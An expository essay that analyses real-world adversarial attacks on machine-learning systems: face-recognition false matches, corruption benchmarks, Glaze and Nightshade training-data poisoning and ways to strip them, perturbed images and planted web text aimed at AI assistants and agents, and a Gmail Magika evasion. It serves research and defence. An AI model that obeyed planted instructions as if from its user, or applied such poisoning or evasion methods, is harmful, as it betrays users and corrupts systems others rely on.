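In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed the expansion of driverless taxis disabled Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Each car would stop with its hazard lights flashing and stay there until someone removed the cone.

The cars arguably behaved correctly, since a vehicle with an unexpected object on its bonnet should not drive off. The activists still got the result they wanted, at a time and place they chose, without knowing anything about the model. Placing a cone on a car takes little technique, as does the proposed attack of knocking over a stop sign instead of perturbing it. But the cones caused traffic delays, and an attacker who wanted a car to crash would need a different method.

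### Wrongful arrests after face searches

Police use face recognition to try to identify an unknown person from a large collection of photographs. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and ranks the stored faces by how close their numbers are to those of the face in the search image. The closest face may belong to an innocent person, particularly if the offender isn't in the collection.

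Searching a large collection of photographs is likely to produce a false match even when the software is accurate. In a hypothetical example, if a collection holds 10 million photographs and each innocent person's photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the match threshold, a search will return 10 innocent people on average. A dark or blurred image of the offender makes false matches more likely because it contains less information to distinguish the offender from people who look similar.

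In January 2020, police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A face search on a grainy still from the shop's video had returned his old driving-licence photograph. The police put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked him out. They held Williams for about 30 hours. In 2023, after a face search and a similar photo line-up, the same force wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face-recognition matches.

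The software made a recognition error in these cases, but the arrests also required several human decisions. A line-up based on a face search is weak evidence, because the search has already selected someone who resembles the offender. A witness who picks that person may only be confirming the resemblance. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face search alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

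None of these arrests required anyone to alter an image. The total of eight is a poor measure of how often such searches go wrong, because a mistaken match is usually discovered only if the police act on it and the suspect can prove his innocence.

### A benchmark for bad images

Researchers have also studied ordinary image problems in the laboratory. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet test photographs altered with 15 kinds of computer-generated corruption, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, motion blur, snow, fog, changes of brightness and heavy compression.

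The benchmark differs from the standard attack game mainly in what it averages over. Let f be the classifier, x a picture and y its correct label. Corruption robustness is

average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

whereas robust accuracy is

P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

The corruptions are the same for every classifier, unlike an attacker's perturbations. A classifier that fails on only a few corruptions can still score well.

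Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each network against AlexNet because some corruptions are harder than others. For each kind of corruption, they added up the network's error rates at the five severities and divided the total by AlexNet's total. The average of the 15 results, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better.

| Network | Error on clean pictures | mCE |
|---|---|---|
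| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 |

ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but it also made fewer on clean ones. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much corruption raised each network's error rate. For example, if fog raised AlexNet's error from 44% to 80% and a newer network's from 24% to 60%, the newer network's error in fog would be only 75% of AlexNet's, but both error rates would have risen by 36 points. The real results were roughly like this, with almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets in how much corruption raised the error rate.

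Later models did much better, so the 2019 figures are a poor guide to current ones. In 2020, Google researchers reached an mCE of 28.3 with Noisy Student, a method that trained a much larger network on 300 million additional unlabelled photographs. Even a low score doesn't guarantee that a car will cope with glare, because the benchmark applies simulated effects, one at a time, to still photographs.

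Adversarial logit pairing, a defence designed to stop norm-bounded perturbations, had already failed against better attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found that it still made a classifier considerably more stable under ordinary small changes, such as slight shifts in brightness or position.

### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gave a geometric reason for such a connection. It starts with a classifier whose decision boundary, the surface that separates one label from another, is flat. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum s = w · x + b and gives the right label when s is positive. The distance from the picture to the boundary is

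d = s / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. Now add Gaussian noise, an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. The score changes by a random amount that also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The classifier errs when the score falls by more than s, which happens with probability

μ = Φ(−d / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Solving for the distance gives

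d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

A standard normal variable falls below −2.33 one time in a hundred. If the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies when σ is 0.1, the boundary is therefore 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the clean picture.

The number of pixels no longer appears in the formula, but it still determines the length of the noise, which is typically σ√n for n pixel values. For a picture with 150,528 values, that is 0.1 × 388, or about 39. Random noise of this length causes an error only 1% of the time, while a change about 167 times shorter, of length 0.23, always reaches the boundary if it is in the right direction. If the weights are all of equal size, this change alters each value by about 0.0006, a fraction of one brightness step. The noise has much less effect for its length because its random changes mostly cancel in the weighted sum.

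The formula also implies that when σ is 0.1, a classifier with a flat boundary must err on fewer than about one in 3.5 million noisy copies of a picture for the boundary to be at least 0.5 away. A distance of 0.5 is still a small change for a large picture. A test on a few thousand copies could not distinguish this classifier from one whose boundary is 0.4 away.

### How far the geometry applies to real networks

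Unless the boundary is assumed to be flat, the error rate on noisy copies does not determine how far the nearest error is from the clean picture. A classifier could err only on noisy copies more than about 39 away from the original. The lengths of the noise cluster so tightly around 38.8 that about 1% of copies would cross this limit. The classifier would have the same 1% error rate as before, but its nearest error would be about 39 away from the clean picture instead of 0.23.

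The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape, but it bounds distances from the noisy copies. If a classifier errs on at least 1% of copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of those copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This holds for the imaginary classifier too, since a typical noisy copy lies only about 0.16 from its limit.

Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks resemble the flat case, using several classifiers of small pictures and of ImageNet photographs. For each picture, they found the amount of noise that caused errors 1% of the time, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. A classifier trained to resist attacks deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted.

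Individual images could differ considerably from the prediction. For one small image, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, but the attack found one at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, Ford and colleagues used the rate at which noise produced the label "miniature poodle" to predict that error at 0.246, and found it at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. Testing with random noise can therefore give a fair estimate of the distance to one kind of error without revealing a much closer error of another kind. The distances found by attacks are also only upper limits, because a better attack might find a nearer error.

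These results make the 2013 discovery less mysterious. Classifiers of that period failed so often in heavy noise that we should expect to find misclassified images very close to ordinary ones, even if the decision boundary has no unusual shape. But the experiment used Gaussian noise, whereas fog or glare changes large areas of an image together. The geometry also doesn't establish whether an attacker's change would survive being printed and then captured by a camera. So we can't infer from a Tesla's failure in low sun that a faint pattern on a sign would fool the same car.

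### What failure rates leave out

Official records include deaths and injuries from ordinary failures, but no comparable record attributes a death or injury to a perturbed image. Reporting practices account for part of this difference. American rules require companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and investigators can obtain the car's data, but no similar rule covers a suspicious sticker that causes no crash. Still, the causes documented so far can be explained without an attacker.

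An ordinary failure rate can't measure what an attacker could do, because an attacker chooses where the failure happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car misses an unaltered stop sign once in 100,000 approaches, and that 1,000 such cars pass a particular junction every day. A car will then miss the sign there about once every 100 days. If someone alters the sign so that cars miss it 5% of the time, about 50 cars will miss it every day.

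Across a country, ordinary errors can cause more missed signs than attacks. With a million junctions like this one, ordinary errors would cause 10,000 missed signs a day, as many as an attacker would cause by altering 200 signs. A manufacturer with limited money would prevent more accidents by reducing ordinary errors, unless attacks were common or the attacker could choose places where a missed sign was especially dangerous.

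Attackers can also exploit ordinary failures. If low sun regularly blinds a camera at one bend in the road, an attacker can wait for a clear evening or point a bright lamp at the camera, without access to the model. The staged attacks on production cars included projected images and a strip of tape. Fixing an ordinary weakness would also stop attackers from exploiting it.

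## Uses for which a small or hidden change is needed

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited to imperceptible changes, and found none. Artists have since provided the clearest candidate by slightly altering their own pictures to stop image generators from learning from them. Researchers have also tested altered pictures on AI assistants and altered files on Gmail's malware scanner.

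### How Glaze changes a picture

Someone can copy an artist's style by downloading as few as 20 of her pictures, fine-tuning an image generator on them (training it a little further), and using it to make new pictures in that style. Glaze, a free program from Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago, alters pictures before the artist posts them, so that a generator trained on them learns the wrong style.

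As Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Glaze*, the program first picks a style T that is quite different from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's, and uses an existing model to redraw her picture x in that style. The redrawn version, Ω(x, T), shows the same scene. Glaze then searches for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Here Φ is a feature extractor, the part of a generator that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing it. The first term moves the altered picture's numbers closer to those of the redrawn one. Because the two pictures differ mainly in style, most of the small change the search makes is to style. Older tools that hid faces from recognition systems altered every kind of feature, and Shan and colleagues found that these tools could not prevent style copying.

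The second term limits how visible the change is. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person by comparing features that a neural network extracts from them. The limit p was 0.05, so a change that scores 0.04 adds nothing to the total, while one that scores 0.08 adds 0.03 times α. This limit serves the same purpose as ε, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of brightness levels, and the search can exceed it with a penalty.

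An artist who uses Glaze needs the change to be small so that her customers see the picture as she made it. She doesn't need to hide the change from the person copying her, and may even announce that she uses Glaze. Over 92% of the 1,156 artists in the study found the changes small enough not to harm the value of their art, which is a weaker requirement than imperceptibility. Glaze's website warns that the changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

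Shan and colleagues also asked artists to compare original pictures with a generator's imitations. The artists rated the protection successful 94% of the time when Stable Diffusion was fine-tuned on protected pictures by four working artists, and under 5% of the time when the pictures were unaltered. In a harder test, where only a quarter of an artist's online work was protected, 87% of the artists surveyed still rated the protection successful.

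### Nightshade and the base model

Glaze protects one artist's style against fine-tuning. Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to damage the general model that a company trains on pictures from across the web. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the tool to deter companies from ignoring requests not to use people's work.

To attack the word "dog", for example, Nightshade takes a photograph of a dog with an ordinary caption and perturbs it until its features resemble those of a cat, keeping the change within an LPIPS score of 0.07. A model that trains on enough of these pictures will start to draw cats when someone asks for a dog. The change has to go unnoticed by people who see the picture online and by the company's staff, who might otherwise remove it from the training data because the picture and caption don't match.

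Nightshade needs few poisoned pictures because even a huge collection contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. In a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, over 92% of the concepts that Shan and colleagues examined appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions. They tested Nightshade on one model trained from scratch on a million pictures and on three existing models updated with 100,000 new ones. The attack on a concept succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures and more than 84% of the time with 200.

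Those numbers would probably be higher for a company training a large model from scratch. For the model trained on a million pictures, an attack needed about 2 poisoned pictures for every 100 clean ones related to the concept. If that ratio held for a concept with 240,000 related pictures, an attacker would need 4,800 poisoned ones. Shan and colleagues trained or updated all the models themselves, so their results don't show that Nightshade has damaged any company's model.

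### Downloads and use

Many artists have wanted these tools. Glaze had five million downloads in its first 21 months, and the total later reached almost seven million, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*. Nightshade had more than 250,000 downloads in five days, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. The University of Cambridge put the total for both at almost nine million in 2025.

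Download counts overstate the number of users, because one person may download each new version. They also leave out artists who use the web version of Glaze. But even if only one download in a hundred led to regular use, tens of thousands of people would be publishing deliberately perturbed pictures. No publicly recorded attack on a deployed image classifier comes close to that scale.

### Altering what a model learns

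Artists use Glaze and Nightshade to alter pictures that a model may later learn from, and the effect appears in other pictures, which the model generates from text prompts. This is not evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that an already trained model misjudges it.

In the standard game, the defender fixes the model first and the attacker then searches for a perturbation that defeats it. The artist, however, has to move first. She chooses her perturbation before she knows which model someone will train, with what settings, or how he will process the picture before training. Once he has downloaded the picture, she can't change his copy, and he can try one method after another until something works.

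### Removing the protection

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that Glaze lost much of its effect when they merely fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with a different, widely available script. They then tried to remove the protection from ten artists' pictures before training. One of their most effective methods was to add random noise to each picture and then clean it up with an existing upscaling model, which enlarges pictures and fills in detail.

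In the study by Hönig and colleagues, people recruited online compared imitations based on pictures whose protection had been removed with imitations based on pictures that were never protected. With the best removal methods, the two could be indistinguishable in quality. The judges were not artists; most artists were reluctant to help with a study that exposed the tools' limits. Artists might well notice flaws that these judges missed, but the researchers point out that the people who might buy an imitation are mostly not artists either.

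The Glaze team confirmed that the method had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. They objected that the method also destroys part of the artist's style, particularly in heavily textured work, and they released version 2.1 with stronger protection. They also rejected what they took to be the paper's main message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. They argued that virus scanners and spam filters are imperfect too, and that artists can update their tools and treat their pictures again.

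One weakness of this comparison is that a better spam filter protects its user from all later spam, but a better version of Glaze does nothing for a picture that someone has already copied. *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reports that in August 2026 someone copied more than 12 million images from Cara, an artists' website whose pages carry tags asking AI developers not to use them. He later apologised and took the data down, but a second person copied images from the site and published them, and those images stayed online despite many removal requests. Any protected pictures in such a collection keep the protection they had when they were copied, while the tools for removing it improve.

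Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, took advantage of the fact that anyone can run the protection tools. They used the tools to produce protected pictures and trained a model to recognise what the tools add. LightShed first decides whether a picture is protected. It then estimates the perturbation, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the last step as a subtraction:

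restored picture = protected picture − estimated perturbation

If Nightshade raises a pixel from 100 to 104 and LightShed estimates the change as 3, LightShed lowers the pixel to 101, removing most of the perturbation. LightShed recognised 99.98% of pictures protected by Nightshade and flagged no unprotected ones. Its code is available only to researchers who ask for it.

If a company detects the artist's protected pictures and leaves them out of its training data, she still gets what she wanted. The protection fails if the company, or someone copying her style, removes the perturbation and trains on the pictures anyway.

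By 2026, removing the protection no longer required a specialised tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to general image-editing models with a short request to remove noise. This worked against six kinds of protection, including hidden watermarks and perturbations meant to prevent deepfakes. For Mist, a tool similar to Glaze, people in a user study preferred the results to LightShed's. More capable editing models removed more of the protection, which is bad for artists because those models keep improving.

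Pleimling and colleagues also tried and failed to design perturbations that would survive their own method. They thought coarser patterns, spread over larger areas of the picture, were more promising. One such watermark resisted the editing models better, but cropping the picture by 0.7% destroyed it. Coarse patterns also survived the camera better than fine ones in the printing experiments. However, a coarser pattern may be easier to see, and artists can't accept much visible change to their work.

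Artists still have some reason to use the tools, because not everyone who copies pictures will bother to remove the perturbations. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* now offers version 2.2 of the tool, but its developers describe Glaze as a stopgap until the law offers better protection.

### Pictures given to AI assistants

AI assistants that read pictures give attackers a new reason to keep a change small. When a person asks an assistant what a photograph found online shows, the person is looking at it too, so an attacker who altered it to mislead the assistant needs the person to overlook the change. The attacker can also deliver the file directly, without a printer or camera in between.

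The transfer experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that hard-to-notice changes can fool commercial models. At 16/255 their attack usually worked, and people who knew that some pictures were altered still missed more than half of the altered ones. A person with no warning and no original for comparison would probably miss more. At 4/255 the attack usually failed against the GPT-6 models, so an attacker who needs the change to be imperceptible is still much less likely to succeed.

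How well an attacker must hide the change depends on the attacker's aim, as two of the attacks in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* show. Disguising a person's identity works only if the user trusts the assistant's answer, and an obviously damaged photograph would undermine that trust. An attacker trying to get a forbidden picture past moderation can leave visible noise, because the people who want to see the picture would tolerate it, as viewers of a pirated boxing match would.

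Unlike an assistant, an agent acts on what it reads, for example by opening web pages and filling in forms. An attack that makes the model misdescribe a picture has succeeded only at the model level. To do harm, the attacker must also make the agent take a particular action and get that action past any checks by the agent's software or its user. A success rate for descriptions therefore can't be converted into a success rate for actions.

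An attacker can often do without a perturbation. An agent that reads a web page also reads any ordinary sentence on it, and may treat that sentence as an instruction from its user. The same could happen with words on a sign in front of a robot's camera. The attacker needs no gradient or copy of the model to write such text, and the text doesn't have to transfer between models as a perturbation does, since any model that can read will read it.

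Readable text does not always have to be hidden, because when an agent works alone, there may be nobody looking at the page. When somebody is looking, the attacker has to hide the text from that person, as whoever wrote the instruction in the Brazilian court petition apparently did. The perturbed pictures are so far a research result, and people have reportedly used text instead.

### Thirteen bytes in an attachment

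Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages. It looks for signs of known malware, identifies the file's type, and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. A neural network called Magika helps to identify the type. It reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tried to make Magika misidentify files so that the files would go to the wrong scanner. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used. Anyone could therefore prepare a white-box attack on part of Gmail, which has a vast number of users. Computing a gradient was worthwhile here, although the attackers in the phishing data relied on old tricks.

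On a test set of 1,130 files, changing five bytes made Magika misclassify a file 90% of the time, if the file did not have to work afterwards. An attacker needs a file that still opens and runs, so the researchers then changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as those in comments. With that restriction, changing 13 bytes made Magika misclassify files 90% of the time for each of seven common file types.

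Fooling Magika was not always enough to get a malicious file past Gmail, because a file whose name ended in ".pdf" went to the PDF scanner however Magika classified it. To test the whole system, the researchers took one malicious PDF that popular virus scanners did not recognise, altered it to fool Magika and simpler type checkers, and removed ".pdf" from its name. Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts.

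This is a system-level success against a real product, but the test used only one file, so it gives no success rate. Nobody would notice the changed bytes, but the file lacked its usual extension, which made the attack more conspicuous. A recipient might hesitate to open such a file, and some computers would not know which program to use. The PDF did open normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux.

Google gave the team permission in advance and worked with them on a defence. Training Magika to resist 15 changed bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%, so Gmail instead scrambles the bytes with a secret key before its private version of the model reads them. An attacker can still compute gradients on the public version, but can no longer use them to choose which bytes to change. Against the defended model, even an attacker with a lot of computing power needed 50 changed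 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The original attacks no longer work on Gmail. As with the flaws researchers found in Cylance's and Proofpoint's products, the case ended in disclosure, with no reported harm to users.

### Few changes and invisible changes

A 13-byte change is small by the L0 norm, which counts changed values, because it alters less than 1% of the bytes Magika reads. But limiting the number of changes is different from requiring that nobody notice them.

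In a picture, a faint grain over every pixel can go unnoticed, while a single white dot on a black background is easy to spot. In a document, changing a thousand bytes of a comment doesn't affect how the page looks, but changing one byte elsewhere can turn a price of $100 into $900.

Nasr and colleagues also argue that an attacker disguising malware does not need to keep the change small. Whether a program is malicious doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a program that still steals passwords after an attacker has changed a thousand bytes is still malware, and the attack works as well as one that changed 13. Photographs are different because a person decides what they show, and altering the picture too much also alters the right answer. Nasr and colleagues counted bytes to measure how fragile the model was and to compare defences, and they say that a real attacker could change more.

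In most common binary formats, an attacker can free up more than a thousand of the first 2,048 bytes to change. The researchers found that even the defended model can fail when someone changes a large number of bytes at random. The 50-byte figure is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to get a file past Gmail, though it does show what attackers lost when they could no longer use the public model as a guide to the private one.

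### Which cases fit the norm-bounded game

In the standard game, the attacker starts from an input he didn't choose, must keep the change small, and acts after the model is fixed. Each case can be checked against these three features.

| Case | Given input? | Small change needed? | Model fixed first? | Use outside research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze and Nightshade | Yes, the artist's own picture | Yes, to avoid spoiling it | No | Widespread |
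| Misleading a person who consults an assistant | Sometimes | Yes, if the person looks closely | Yes | No recorded case |
| Misleading an agent that works alone | Rarely | Usually not | Yes | Recorded with text, not with perturbations |
| Malware sent through Gmail | No | No | Yes | One test by researchers |

The artists' tools come closest to the standard research setting in what they require of the picture. An artist can't swap her painting for another one or cover it with a sticker, and she cares how visible the change is. The 2018 survey of attackers contains nothing quite like this. But in the standard setting the attacker responds to a finished classifier, whereas an artist alters her picture first and whoever trains on it can respond. Research on the standard setting is therefore a poor guide to how well the tools will last. A classifier's resistance to every change up to 8/255 has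 no bearing on whether someone can clean a picture before training on it.

Misleading a person through their assistant is the attack at the time of use that best fits the game. But the attacker can often choose which photograph to alter, and a person without the original may accept a change of 16/255 as ordinary noise. The strict version of the game would apply only to an attacker who must alter one particular picture that its viewers know well, such as a famous news photograph.

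The Gmail attack only resembles an imperceptible-perturbation attack. It used the same kind of gradient search, and its results were reported against a norm, but the real constraint was that the file had to keep working. In the scheme of Gilmer and colleagues, a malware author belongs in the same category as a spammer because he can submit any file that carries the necessary content.
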